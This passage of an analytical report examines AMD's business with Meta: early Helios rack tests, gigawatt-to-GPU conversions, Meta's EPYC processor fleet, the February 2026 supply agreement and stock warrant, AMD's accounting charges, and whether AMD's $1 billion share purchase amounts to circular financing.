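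This went slightly further than the October announcement, since "online" means connected and working, and the latest models are more demanding than test programs. But it doesn't show that Meta was using the racks in production. A company can run its newest model on a rack to test the rack, and Su's remark about workloads covered customers in general. The next day 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*, still described Meta as testing early systems, citing Reuters. As of early November, Meta had working racks under test, and some of them may have been doing useful work.

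Wheatley's article also mistakenly calls Meta's racks "Helion" once. Helion is a different AMD product, a rack filled with CPUs and no GPUs. The article also credits Meta with the news that the racks were running, but AMD announced it. Nearly everything public about Helios at Meta comes from AMD, which has an interest in describing progress favorably.

Su expected Helios deployments across all of AMD's customers to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, as computer makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began shipping their own versions. AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, according to 박, which is $3.6 billion more than in the third quarter. If Helios accounted for the entire increase and AMD earned only $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest figure that fits its description of "double digit billions", the increase would correspond to about 0.36 gigawatts,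 shared among at least five customers. The true figure could be somewhat higher if sales of other products fell, or lower if AMD earned more per gigawatt. Either way, Meta is unlikely to have a full gigawatt of Helios by the end of 2026. AMD never promised that it would, since the February agreement scheduled only the first shipments for this year.

The Next Web gave a later timetable in an article on the Helios design, with engineering samples shipping in the second half of 2026 and mass production beginning in the second quarter of 2027. This conflicts with AMD's statement in July that Helios was in production, and with Su's statement in November that the MI455X had shipped in volume during the third quarter. Su's statement deserves more weight because she was telling investors about a quarter that had already ended, and a false claim would expose AMD to legal action. The two accounts may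 conflict less than they seem to if the article used "mass production" to mean producing racks in very large numbers. AMD's own plans also put most of the growth in 2027. AMD has not confirmed a delay, but it has not given a monthly or quarterly rack count that would let outsiders check its progress either.

### What Meta learned from earlier Instinct GPUs

Meta had used AMD's GPUs for years before the first Helios rack arrived. By February it had deployed "hundreds of megawatts" of the MI300 and MI350 series, so its older AMD GPUs almost certainly far outnumber those in its Helios racks.

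The work began with the MI300X, which Meta used for live workloads while engineers from both companies improved ROCm. With the MI350 series they moved on to training, including the ranking and recommendation models that decide which posts and advertisements people see. 杨 describes how a joint project to train recommendation models on the MI350X led to improvements in PyTorch, ROCm and Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. Other developers will be able to use these improvements.

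This experience matters because software has long been an obstacle to moving AI work from Nvidia to AMD. PyTorch runs a developer's model on the GPU by calling kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If a kernel is missing or slow on AMD's hardware, the whole model may fail or run slowly, however fast the chip is. The two companies had to find and fix many of these problems when running real services on the MI300X and MI350.

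When an analyst asked in February how much of Meta's software would be specific to its own chip, Su answered that "95-plus percent" of the work could serve the rest of AMD's range, because the custom GPU uses the same MI450 architecture. If so, Meta's tests on standard Helios racks would also prepare its software for the custom version.

The hardware experience carries over less well. Helios is AMD's first production rack-scale AI system, according to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*. Running thousands of separate eight-GPU servers teaches an operator little about a network that joins 72 GPUs or a cooling loop that serves all of them. A fault that once took eight GPUs out of service could now affect a whole rack. Meta's record with Instinct is good evidence that its software can use AMD's GPUs, but much weaker evidence that Helios will be reliable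 at scale.

In the October announcement, AMD also said its Instinct GPUs supported Meta's Muse Spark Open models on the day they came out. That shows the models could run on AMD hardware, but not that Meta runs them there. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg called AMD "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models". The remark does not mention Helios, and it could be true of EPYC processors and older Instinct GPUs alone. Meta trained the Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, which uses Nvidia GPUs.

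### Converting a gigawatt into racks

Converting a gigawatt into racks shows how far a test installation is from the scale of the supply agreement. ServeTheHome's figure of 245 kilowatts of heat per rack can serve as the power each rack uses, since nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. TechNews' *AMD Helios 支援 246 kW AI 機櫃，電力架構再升級* (2026) reports that a data-center design published by AMD and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric allows almost the same amount, up to 246 kilowatts for each Helios rack.

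If the gigawatt covers only the racks, the calculation is:

- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 245 kilowatts ≈ 4,080 racks
- 4,080 racks × 72 ≈ 294,000 GPUs

If the gigawatt covers the whole site, some of it goes to pumps, chillers, electrical conversion, storage and the switches between racks rather than to the Helios racks themselves. Adding 20% to each rack's own power is a reasonable allowance for these uses at a modern liquid-cooled site, and adding 40% is a cautious one, though neither figure comes from AMD or Meta.

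| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios racks only | 245 kilowatts | 4,080 | 294,000 |
| Racks plus 20% | 294 kilowatts | 3,400 | 245,000 |
| Racks plus 40% | 343 kilowatts | 2,915 | 210,000 |

A fair summary is 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs per gigawatt, but AMD's wording doesn't make clear which row is right. The February release doesn't define its gigawatts. They could even mean the power of the GPUs alone, which would give a higher count than any row in the table. AMD's July article describes the same commitment as six gigawatts of "infrastructure based on AMD GPUs", which sounds more like complete systems.

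The range should also stay wide because 245 kilowatts is a maximum. If racks usually draw less, an operator could fit more of them into the same supply. The custom GPU may also need a different amount of power from the MI455X. The result can't be multiplied by six to cover the whole agreement, because later gigawatts will use later GPUs. AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027, in a new rack called Helios 500.

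By the same arithmetic, one percent of a gigawatt is about 41 racks with 2,900 GPUs, roughly the size of the 10.4-megawatt cluster in the Schneider design. Ten racks would be about a quarter of one percent. AMD has not said whether Meta has more or fewer than ten.

By the same conversion, a full gigawatt of Helios, with 18 CPUs in each rack, would contain between 52,000 and 73,000 Venice processors. That is far fewer than the "millions" of EPYC chips that AMD says Meta has deployed.

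## Reading the claim of millions of EPYC processors

In October AMD said that Meta had deployed "millions" of EPYC processors over several generations, including the ones behind Muse. AMD had already been using that figure for eight months, though Lilly called it one of the announcement's more interesting revelations. AMD wrote in its release of 24 February that Meta had been "deploying millions of AMD EPYC CPUs", and Su also said "millions" on that day's call with analysts. AMD repeated the figure in its July article on the partnership.

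Coverage of the October announcement mentions no new CPU order, quantity or delivery date alongside this running total. Because AMD used the same word, "millions", in February, July and October, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta added a hundred thousand processors in those months or more than a million.

### Four generations in one number

The July article lists the generations as Milan, Bergamo, Turin "and now Venice". These are AMD's code names for successive server processors, each with more cores than the last. A core is the part of a processor that runs a program, so a processor with more cores can run more programs at once.

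| Code name | EPYC generation | Launched | Most cores per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | Third | 2021 | 64 |
| Bergamo | Fourth | 2023 | 128 |
| Turin | Fifth | 2024 | 192 |
| Venice | Sixth | 2026 | 256 |

AMD said the companies had worked together on these four generations, which doesn't necessarily mean that Meta had deployed all of them. In July Meta was still testing Venice servers in its labs, so nearly all of the "millions" must be older processors.

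A count of processors also gives a Milan and a Venice equal weight, although the largest Venice has four times as many cores as the largest Milan. If Meta replaced four old processors with one new one, AMD's running total would rise by one while the number in service fell by three.

### What the processors do

AMD divides CPU work in an AI data center into three jobs. A general-purpose server runs databases and ordinary applications, a host CPU feeds the GPUs, and a sandbox CPU runs AI agents and the code they write.

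Most of Meta's EPYC processors probably deliver pages, messages and videos to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta started buying them for this work before chatbots became popular.

Muse is the clearest example of the sandbox job. According to 杨, EPYC processors support the "dedicated computing environments" behind the agent, and 孙 adds that Muse uses them to run browsers, execute code and call other software tools. A dedicated environment is an isolated space on a server, so an agent working on one person's email can't reach another person's files, and a faulty program can damage only its own space. The environment uses memory and some processor time for as long as the agent is working, even when the model on the GPU is idle.

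About a quarter of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by late October used it every day, which is 2.5 million people. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many processors that takes. AMD's own comparisons use threads as a stand-in for agents. A thread is one stream of instructions, and each EPYC core can run two, so the largest Turin has 384. If the agents of all 2.5 million daily users were running at the same moment:

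- at one thread each, 2.5 million ÷ 384 ≈ 6,500 processors
- at four threads each, 10 million ÷ 384 ≈ 26,000 processors

The true figure is uncertain because a browser can need several threads while a page loads and almost none while it waits. Meta may also use smaller versions of the chip. Even so, Muse in its first weeks can account for only a small part of a fleet of millions of processors.

The result changes if Muse grows as Meta intends. Meta wants to be able to serve more than a billion people within a few years. If the share of daily users stayed the same, that would mean 250 million agents. At one thread each, they would fill about 490,000 of the largest Venice processors, which have 512 threads, and at four threads each, almost two million. Meta also plans to cut the computing cost of each unit of service to less than a tenth within a year by using idle capacity, more efficient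 models and better inference. Two of those three measures mainly save GPU time, so the CPU's share of the cost could rise.

Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, made a similar point at AMD's July event. He said that code written by agents "still needs to run somewhere" and that he thought CPUs had become "at least as important, if not more" than GPUs, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). He was speaking at a supplier's event, but Meta buys both kinds of chip and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its need for either.

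### Lead customer for Venice

AMD calls Meta "a lead customer" for Venice. In the chip industry this usually means a buyer that receives early samples, tells the designer what it needs and is among the first to install the product in quantity. The term doesn't commit the buyer to a number of chips, and "a" implies there could be other lead customers. Meta seems to have influenced the design, since AMD expected Venice to offer customization "in areas especially important to Meta's workloads".

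In May, AMD (2026) announced that the manufacturer TSMC had begun raising production of the Venice processor in Taiwan on its 2-nanometer process, its most advanced. In July, AMD said Venice was in full production. It called the early results from Meta's labs "promising" and said the teams were preparing for deployment at scale.

In November Su told analysts that AMD had begun "revenue shipments" of Venice in the third quarter, meaning paid deliveries rather than samples. According to Kovar, she also said that cloud providers were installing Venice in the fourth quarter and would start renting it out in early 2027. She didn't say that Meta had finished its tests. The only Venice processors that AMD has clearly placed in Meta's data centers are those in the first Helios racks.

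AMD says Venice delivers up to 1.8 times the performance of the previous generation. Part of that gain comes from the extra cores. If AMD compared the largest versions, the increase from 192 to 256 cores would account for a factor of 1.33, and each core would be about 35% faster. The 1.8 figure comes from AMD's own benchmarks, and Meta has not published results from its labs.

### What is known of Verano

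In February AMD described Verano as a "next-generation" EPYC processor that it had worked on closely with Meta. It later turned out to belong to the same sixth generation as Venice. AMD has since named it EPYC 9006 LP and narrowed its purpose to serving as the host CPU in GPU racks. AMD's next rack, Helios 500, will combine Verano with MI500 GPUs, according to Fierce Network.

Su first showed the chip publicly on 12 October, two weeks before the Meta announcement. Martin (2026) noted in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* that it is the first EPYC processor that can use LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. This memory suits an AI rack because the CPUs and GPUs share limited electricity. The launch is due in 2027. The number of cores is unsettled. 박 (2026) notes in *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* that AMD earlier gave the number as 72, while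 press reports put it as high as 192.

If Verano is mainly a host CPU, the number Meta buys will depend on how many AMD GPU racks it installs. Venice can also go into the ordinary servers that make up most of Meta's fleet, so it is more likely to add large numbers to the "millions".

### AMD's server sales in November

AMD's third-quarter results show strong demand for its server CPUs, but not how much came from Meta. Sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier, while AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. Su said the largest operators bought EPYC servers to run more of their internal services as well as to rent out. She called personal and business agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" and gave Muse and OpenAI's Dots as examples, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

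AMD didn't report server CPU revenue separately in these figures, but it expects AI chip revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. CPUs were therefore still ahead in the third quarter, with roughly half or more of the $8.5 billion in data-center revenue, or at least about $4 billion from all customers.

AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027. Three months earlier, it had forecast growth of more than 70%. AMD said it raised the forecast because customers had enlarged their plans and it had secured more supply. Demand still exceeded what it could deliver. AMD depends on other companies for silicon wafers, the substrates on which chips sit, and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any of these limits how many processors it can ship.

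When processors are scarce, Meta's position as a lead customer is more valuable if it means Meta gets them sooner, but AMD has not said that it does. Revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of processors sold, because chips with more cores normally sell for more. AMD could double its server revenue while shipping far fewer than twice as many chips.

Su expects the whole server CPU market to reach about $220 billion a year by 2030. In July, AMD forecast "more than $200 billion". Fierce Network cautioned that such projections come from a vendor with an interest in them. They also don't show how much Meta will buy.

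### What "millions" leaves out

The number still in service is unknown but may be close to the total. Large operators typically keep a server for five or six years, and Milan, the oldest generation on AMD's list, came out in 2021, so the first Milan servers would only now be reaching retirement.

Yearly orders are much harder to estimate. In ordinary usage, "millions" could mean anywhere from two million to nine million. That would be 360,000 to 1.6 million processors a year if Meta's purchases were spread evenly over the five and a half years since Milan's launch. They were surely uneven, so this range doesn't show how many Meta bought in 2026.

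AMD has not disclosed what Meta pays either, and buyers of this size negotiate prices well below the published ones. At an assumed price of $5,000 per processor, used only for illustration, Meta would pay between $1.8 billion and $8.2 billion a year for the range above. This estimate is too rough to show how much AMD earns from Meta's CPUs or how that compares with its $1 billion investment.

On the February call, AMD said that EPYC ran "the majority of core services" across Meta's data centers. This is the strongest public evidence that AMD is a main supplier of Meta's CPUs. It doesn't establish AMD's share of Meta's servers, because a company can run most of its important services on one brand while owning many servers of another. AMD also didn't define "core" or give the total number of servers, which is needed to convert "millions" into a percentage.

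### Nvidia and Arm-based processors at Meta

Meta also buys CPUs from Nvidia. StorageNewsletter (2026) reported that Meta reached an agreement with Nvidia only days before it signed with AMD in February. In October, Meta said it would use more of Nvidia's Vera CPUs along with Rubin GPUs. According to Deutscher, a Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs for its 72 GPUs, twice as many CPUs as a Helios rack. Every 100,000 Rubin GPUs Meta installs in these racks will therefore come with 50,000 Vera CPUs. That is far fewer than "millions", but AMD can't compete to supply those CPUs because Nvidia sells the rack as one product.

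Vera uses the Arm instruction set, the list of commands a processor understands, while EPYC uses the older x86 set. Programs built for one don't run directly on the other. This helps AMD keep customers that depend on x86 software they buy from other companies. It helps less with Meta, which writes much of its own software and can rebuild it for Arm.

AMD argues that Venice is the better choice. It estimates that a rack of servers limited to 100 kilowatts can hold 2.08 times as many cores with the largest Venice processor as with Vera, which has 88 cores. The comparison doesn't measure how much work each core does, so it would favor AMD even if Vera's cores were considerably faster.

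The more serious threat to AMD is that Meta might choose Arm-based CPUs for its ordinary servers, where most of its EPYC processors are. Such a change would not be visible in AMD's running total, which rises with every EPYC processor Meta buys, even if rivals sell Meta many more. On the February call, Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers asked Su about a competitor's efforts to sell Arm-based CPUs without GPUs. She answered that customers need "all different types of compute" and that AMD was well placed, but she gave no figure for AMD's share at Meta.

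## Comparing the purchase with the February 2026 supply agreement

Most of the hardware in AMD's October announcement was already part of the supply agreement that the two companies announced on 24 February 2026. The warrant that AMD gave Meta under that agreement could also transfer far more stock than the $1 billion purchase. A fair comparison depends on how much of the February agreement is firm.

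### What Meta committed to buy

The February deal amended the master purchase agreement that AMD and Meta signed in May 2023, which sets general terms for many separate orders. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reported the deal to US regulators, Meta made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt of Instinct GPUs. Meta can buy the GPUs itself or have an authorized third party buy them for its sole benefit, so some purchases may never appear in Meta's own capital expenditure.

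In the filing, AMD measured the commitment in "gigawatt equivalent" of certain GPUs. The wording suggests that the contract has a formula for converting GPUs into gigawatts, but the formula is not public.

The deal's "up to" wording applies to the other five gigawatts. Meta used the words "up to 6GW" in its own statement, and Su told analysts that Meta was "expected to deploy" six gigawatts. Some coverage dropped the qualification. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that Meta "will deploy" the full six over five years. The headline refers to AMD stock, which Meta can acquire through the warrant, not to the Meta shares that AMD later bought.

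On AMD's February call, Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked whether Meta could opt out of its orders or whether the contract was "take or pay", meaning that a buyer must pay even for goods it does not take. Su replied that the first gigawatt was committed and that AMD had "very good near-term visibility". She did not say what would happen if Meta bought less, and any penalty for doing so is not public.

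The agreement is looser on CPUs. AMD called Meta a lead customer for Venice and Verano without giving a quantity, and CPU purchases do not count towards the warrant.

| Part of the agreement | How firm it was in February |
|---|---|
| First gigawatt of Instinct GPUs | Binding commitment by Meta |
| Second to sixth gigawatts | Expected, with no binding commitment disclosed |
| Start of shipments | Scheduled for the second half of 2026 |
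| Venice and Verano CPUs | Lead-customer status, with no quantity |
| Aligned plans for chips, systems and software | Cooperation, with no stated volume or deadline |

### Estimates of the agreement's value

AMD has not published a total value for the agreement. It gave only a range of "double digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, and Su declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) put the total at more than $100 billion, and Fortune (2026) put it at up to $100 billion.

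At $100 billion for six gigawatts, each gigawatt is worth about $16.7 billion, which fits AMD's range. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of that range, six gigawatts would bring in $60 billion. Meta's binding commitment of one gigawatt is worth about $10 billion to $17 billion at these rates. The rest of the $100 billion depends on orders that Meta did not have to place.

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, told Su on the February call that under the deal AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock in return for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, which looked to him like "an even swap". He also asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if the product was so good.

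Su answered that the deal would raise AMD's earnings per share. She added that supplying Meta at this scale would improve AMD's software and future products, and that AMD's shareholders would benefit along with Meta if the purchase and share-price targets were met.

Su's claim about earnings per share is plausible on Arya's numbers, because profit would grow faster than the number of shares. AMD's third-quarter profit of $2.428 billion came to $1.46 per share, which implies about 1.66 billion shares. Another 160 million would raise that count by 9.6%. Net income of $30 billion to $35 billion over five years is $6 billion to $7 billion a year, or 43% to 50% of AMD's adjusted profit at its third-quarter pace.

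That does not answer Arya's objection, because the extra profit lasts only as long as the purchases, while the new shares are permanent. Earnings per share can rise for five years even if the stock AMD gives away is worth as much as everything it earns from the deal. Su's wider argument therefore matters more. The deal benefits AMD's shareholders if it leads to sales AMD would not otherwise have made, to Meta or anyone else.

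Investors seem to have sided with Su at first, as AMD's shares rose 8% on the day, according to SiliconANGLE. Arya's $30 billion implies a price of about $188 a share, or about $310 billion for all of AMD, so the rise added roughly $25 billion. Investors already knew about the warrant, so that gain is what they thought the deal was worth after allowing for the new shares. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have contributed to the rise.

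### How the warrant works

AMD issued the warrant on 23 February 2026, and it expires on 23 February 2031. Meta can obtain shares only if three kinds of condition are met:

1. **Purchases.** The first tranche, or portion, vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt of GPUs. All 160 million shares can vest only if Meta buys six gigawatts.
2. **AMD's share price.** The stock must reach set thresholds, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
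3. **Technical and commercial conditions.** Meta must fulfill these before it can exercise a tranche that has vested.

AMD removed the size of each tranche, the price thresholds below $600, and the technical and commercial conditions from the public version of its *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026). Any calculation that gives Meta a sixth of the shares for each gigawatt is therefore based on an assumption.

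The warrant gives Meta no voting rights or dividends until Meta exercises it. Shares that have not vested by the expiry date lapse, as do vested shares for which Meta has not met the exercise conditions. They also lapse if AMD ends the purchase agreement early for cause. If Meta has committed to exercise but is still waiting for regulators' approval, it gets up to 180 more days.

The warrant's expiry date may give Meta a reason to buy sooner. Bloomberg described a five-year period beginning in the second half of 2026. That period would end in the second half of 2031, several months after the warrant expires, so Meta would have to finish buying early to collect every share. Su spoke only of "five years", which could also run from February 2026 and end when the warrant does.

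Exercising the whole warrant would cost Meta $1.6 million. It could also pay with some of the shares, and the contract gives a formula for this:

- shares received = shares exercised × (market price − $0.01) ÷ market price

At a market price of $600, Meta would give up about 2,667 of its 160 million shares and pay no cash. This price is an average over the five trading days before the exercise, so a one-day jump or fall has a limited effect.

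Meta cannot transfer the warrant without AMD's consent, except to companies Meta controls. It can sell the shares it obtains, subject to limits that include a confidential list of parties to whom it may not sell directly.

News reports describe the warrant as an option on up to 10% of AMD, which is roughly the ratio of its 160 million shares to those that already exist. Once AMD had issued them, Meta would own 8.8% of the larger total. OpenAI holds a similar warrant, and if both companies exercised in full, they would together own about a sixth of AMD, according to *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026). Meta's half would be about 8%.

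### What the warrant was worth in late October

The value of the warrant at any moment is:

- shares vested × (AMD's share price − $0.01)

At $600, with all 160 million shares vested, this gives 160 million × $599.99, or about $96.0 billion.

Almost certainly no shares had vested by late October, because the first tranche requires a full gigawatt of shipments and Meta had only just installed its first Helios racks. The formula therefore puts the value of what Meta had earned by then at zero, whatever AMD's share price.

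The potential value was large. AMD's stock fell 10.88% to close at $504.80 on 30 October, then closed at $466.84 on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The 10.88% fall implies a close of about $566 on 29 October, two days after AMD announced its investment in Meta.

| Date | AMD share price | Value if all 160 million shares had vested |
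|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2026 | About $566 | $90.6 billion |
| 30 October 2026 | $504.80 | $80.8 billion |
| 2 November 2026 | $466.84 | $74.7 billion |
| Final price threshold | $600 | $96.0 billion |

The fall in the share price on 30 October alone reduced the warrant's potential value by almost $10 billion, about ten times what AMD planned to spend on Meta's shares. Any value quoted for the warrant should therefore include the date of the share price used.

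None of the three closing prices reached $600, the only threshold that AMD has disclosed. The stock may well have passed the lower thresholds, since it had roughly tripled since February, but nobody outside the two companies can check. It is also unknown whether one day's closing price is enough or the stock has to stay above a threshold for some time. Even if the stock had passed a threshold, Meta would not have received any shares before the first gigawatt shipped.

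For the same reasons, the largest figures in the press need careful reading. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, valued each company's warrant at about $72.6 billion in late November, or roughly $454 a share for all 160 million shares. But the last tranche cannot vest unless the stock reaches $600, so a holder could not collect all the shares if AMD never rose above $454. The $72.6 billion is a useful measure of scale, but Meta did not own stock worth that much.

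A rough estimate of the first tranche is more relevant to the next year or two. If the tranches were equal, Meta would receive 26.7 million shares for each gigawatt, worth $13.5 billion at the price of 30 October. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, the stock would be worth about 80% of what Meta had paid for the hardware. AMD may have made the first tranche much smaller to keep Meta buying, in which case the percentage would be lower. Much of the stock's estimated value comes from the rise in AMD's share price since February. At about $188, the price implied by Arya's figure that month, the same shares would have been worth $5 billion.

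Su defended the warrant by arguing that AMD's shareholders would gain too. At $600 a share, AMD's existing 1.66 billion shares would be worth about $1 trillion, compared with roughly $310 billion in February, so the shareholders could give Meta $96 billion of stock and still be far better off. The weakness in this argument is that the stock could reach the price thresholds because of demand for server CPUs or orders from other customers, and Meta would benefit just as much.

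On 30 October, the warrant's potential value was about 81 times AMD's $1 billion purchase, so just under two million of its shares (1.2%) would have been worth as much as the purchase. The ratio understates the difference because AMD gets stock of about equal value for its $1 billion, while its return on the warrant would have to come from selling GPUs.

### How the warrant reduces AMD's revenue

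When a company gives stock to a customer for buying its products, US accounting rules generally treat the stock as a discount. Suppose a customer pays AMD $15 billion for GPUs and receives AMD shares worth $2 billion in return for the purchase. AMD reports $13 billion of revenue, even though it received $15 billion in cash. The stock is not treated as a discount if the customer provides a separate product or service in return for it.

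AMD and Meta agreed in the contract to treat the warrant as "a sales discount, allowance, or rebate" for tax purposes. The reasoning is the same as for financial reporting, although the rules differ.

A company generally bases the discount on the warrant's value at the time of the grant and spreads it over the sales that earn the shares. That value is lower than the number of shares times the market price because it reflects the chance that some shares never vest. Arya's $30 billion figure doesn't account for that chance, so it is a rough upper limit. Spread over six gigawatts, it comes to $5 billion per gigawatt, or 30% of $16.7 billion. The actual deduction should be smaller, since AMD's stock had to triple from its February price before the last tranche could vest.

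AMD has not made clear whether its "double digit billions" per gigawatt is the amount before or after this deduction. The distinction matters because AMD's reported sales could differ from what Meta pays by billions of dollars per gigawatt.

### The $1.1 billion charge in the third quarter

The warrants also affected AMD's profit in the third quarter of 2026. Blackwood reported a $1.097 billion change in the fair value of "customer warrant liabilities". AMD records its obligation to deliver the shares as a liability and revalues it each quarter. It records a loss when the liability grows, for example because its stock has risen, and can record a gain if the stock falls.

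AMD's $1.097 billion charge equaled 66 cents a share and came as the company began shipping its MI450 GPUs, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). "Cost" is slightly misleading, since AMD paid no cash. The charge covers two warrants, one given to Meta and an earlier one given to OpenAI for the same number of shares at the same price (AMD, 2025). AMD has not said how much of the charge relates to Meta.

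The warrant charge is probably separate from the deduction from revenue. AMD reported operating income of $2.832 billion under standard accounting rules (GAAP) and $3.923 billion on its own adjusted, or non-GAAP, basis. The $1.091 billion difference is slightly less than the warrant charge. Companies normally also add back other costs, such as employees' stock awards, to reach adjusted operating income, so the warrant charge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. AMD more likely recorded the charge after operating income, which would also help explain why its GAAP operating income rose 42% from the previous quarter while its net income rose only 6%.

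The accounting for customer warrants was one of the main topics of AMD's November call, according to 东方财富网. Its summary describes the revaluation as a large non-cash item that affects GAAP profit but not adjusted results or free cash flow. Neither management's comments on how the warrants affect revenue nor the amount, if any, that AMD deducted from third-quarter revenue has been confirmed.

Leaving the revaluation out of adjusted profit is reasonable for judging how AMD's business performed in one quarter, because the amount depends heavily on the stock price. But the dilution is still a cost to shareholders. When Hu said in February that the Meta deal would increase earnings per share, she was referring to the adjusted measure.

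The $1.1 billion charge is unrelated to AMD's $1 billion investment, although AMD disclosed them a week apart and both involve Meta. The charge belongs to a quarter that ended in September, before AMD announced the investment. AMD will record the Meta shares as an asset, and buying them does not reduce revenue or profit. Later changes in their price will normally affect AMD's profit.

### AMD's results and forecast

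AMD's third-quarter revenue of $13.377 billion was 16% higher than in the second quarter. Data centers accounted for $8.546 billion of it, or 64%, up from 47% a year earlier, according to Kovar. The data-center business's operating margin rose to about 34%, from 25% a year earlier. Sales of PC and gaming chips fell 8% to $3.7 billion.

AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. The midpoint would be 27% higher than third-quarter revenue. AMD expects its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 56% to about 55%. For 2027, it expects revenue to grow by more than 80%, with data centers supplying over 80% of sales.

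The single gigawatt that Meta has committed to buy under the February agreement would bring AMD $16.7 billion, about as much as the revenue AMD expects from all its customers in the fourth quarter. The $1 billion investment is about 6% of that sum and 1% of the $100 billion estimate for all six gigawatts, but about 41% of AMD's third-quarter net income.

### What October added

Neither company disclosed new GPU or CPU purchase volumes in October. Su had already discussed the custom GPU, Verano and the MI500 series in February.

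Even the Helios news was already partly public. When AMD (2026) reported its second-quarter results in August, it listed Meta among the companies where Helios "is being deployed".

| Subject | Agreed or announced before October 2026 | Added in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's investment in Meta | None announced | Plan to buy $1 billion of stock |
| GPU volume | Up to six gigawatts, with a binding commitment for the first | No new volume |
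| Helios at Meta | Under test by July, "being deployed" in August | First racks installed and under test |
| Wider Helios deployment | Shipments for the first gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Expected "in the near future", with no date or quantity |
| Custom MI450 GPU | Shipments planned from the second half of 2026 | Still to come, with no new date |
| EPYC CPUs in use | "Millions" | The same figure, with Muse as a new use |
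| Venice and Verano CPUs | Meta a lead customer for both | No new order or quantity |
| MI500 GPUs | In development, with AMD expecting to learn from Meta's workloads | Joint work expected to shape the design |
| Meta's warrant | Up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each | No change disclosed |

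## Judging whether AMD is financing its own sales

AMD's share purchase was the main new fact in the October announcement, and it would send money from a supplier to one of its customers. Critics object to this kind of deal, which they call circular financing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a chipmaker invests $100 million in a startup that has no other money, and the startup spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $100 million of sales, but it has handed over the chips and holds only shares in the startup. If the startup fails, the chipmaker has given its products away after reporting growing sales.

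Some AI deals have looked a lot like this. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI to help pay for data centers, and OpenAI committed to filling them with Nvidia chips. Almost every article that worries about an AI bust mentions such deals, according to Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*

Other loops are harmless. Cape Fear Advisors calls circular financing "ordinary" and gives the trade receivable, a bill that a customer has yet to pay, as its simplest form. A supplier that ships goods today and waits 60 days for payment has lent the customer the price. So the fact that money moves both ways between AMD and Meta settles very little. These questions are more useful:

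1. Does the supplier's money make possible purchases that the customer could not otherwise afford?
2. Does the customer get the money only if it buys from the supplier?
3. Do the supplier's reported sales make demand look stronger than it would be without the money?

The answers can differ within one deal. A rich customer may accept a conditional payment it doesn't need, which then works like a discount, while a poor customer may receive money with no conditions and spend it with the supplier anyway.

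### The flows between AMD and Meta

| From | To | What moves | Size | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Meta, through the banks in the share sale | Cash, in return for Meta shares | $1 billion, once | None disclosed |
| Meta | AMD | Cash, in return for GPUs and CPUs | About $10 billion to $17 billion for the first gigawatt of GPUs, with CPUs for other servers on top | Binding for the first gigawatt |
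| AMD | Meta | AMD shares at one cent each | Up to 160 million shares | GPU shipments, AMD's share price and other terms |

For the $1 billion to finance AMD's own sales, it would have to go all the way round: from AMD to the banks, from the banks to Meta when the forward sale settles, and from Meta back to AMD as payment for chips. Most of it would probably go elsewhere, because Meta also spends on buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. A rough estimate assumes that Meta takes the whole first gigawatt in a year when it spends $140 billion:

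- AMD's share of Meta's spending: $10 billion to $17 billion ÷ $140 billion ≈ 7% to 12%
- Amount returning to AMD: 7% to 12% of $1 billion ≈ $70 million to $120 million

This already assumes that Meta's spending rises by the full $1 billion, which is doubtful because Meta has plenty of other money. Meta could spend more of that money on AMD hardware, but the October investment could still pay for no more than $1 billion of chips.

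The warrant creates a second, potentially much larger loop. After a portion vests and Meta exercises it, Meta can sell the AMD shares and use the cash for anything, including more AMD GPUs. Stock market investors would supply the cash, and AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost. If the portions were equal, the shares for the first gigawatt would have been worth about $13.5 billion at the 30 October price, more than 13 times the October investment. Meta can't use them to pay for that gigawatt, since they vest only after AMD has shipped it, but it could use them to help pay for the second.

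### Whether Meta needed AMD's money

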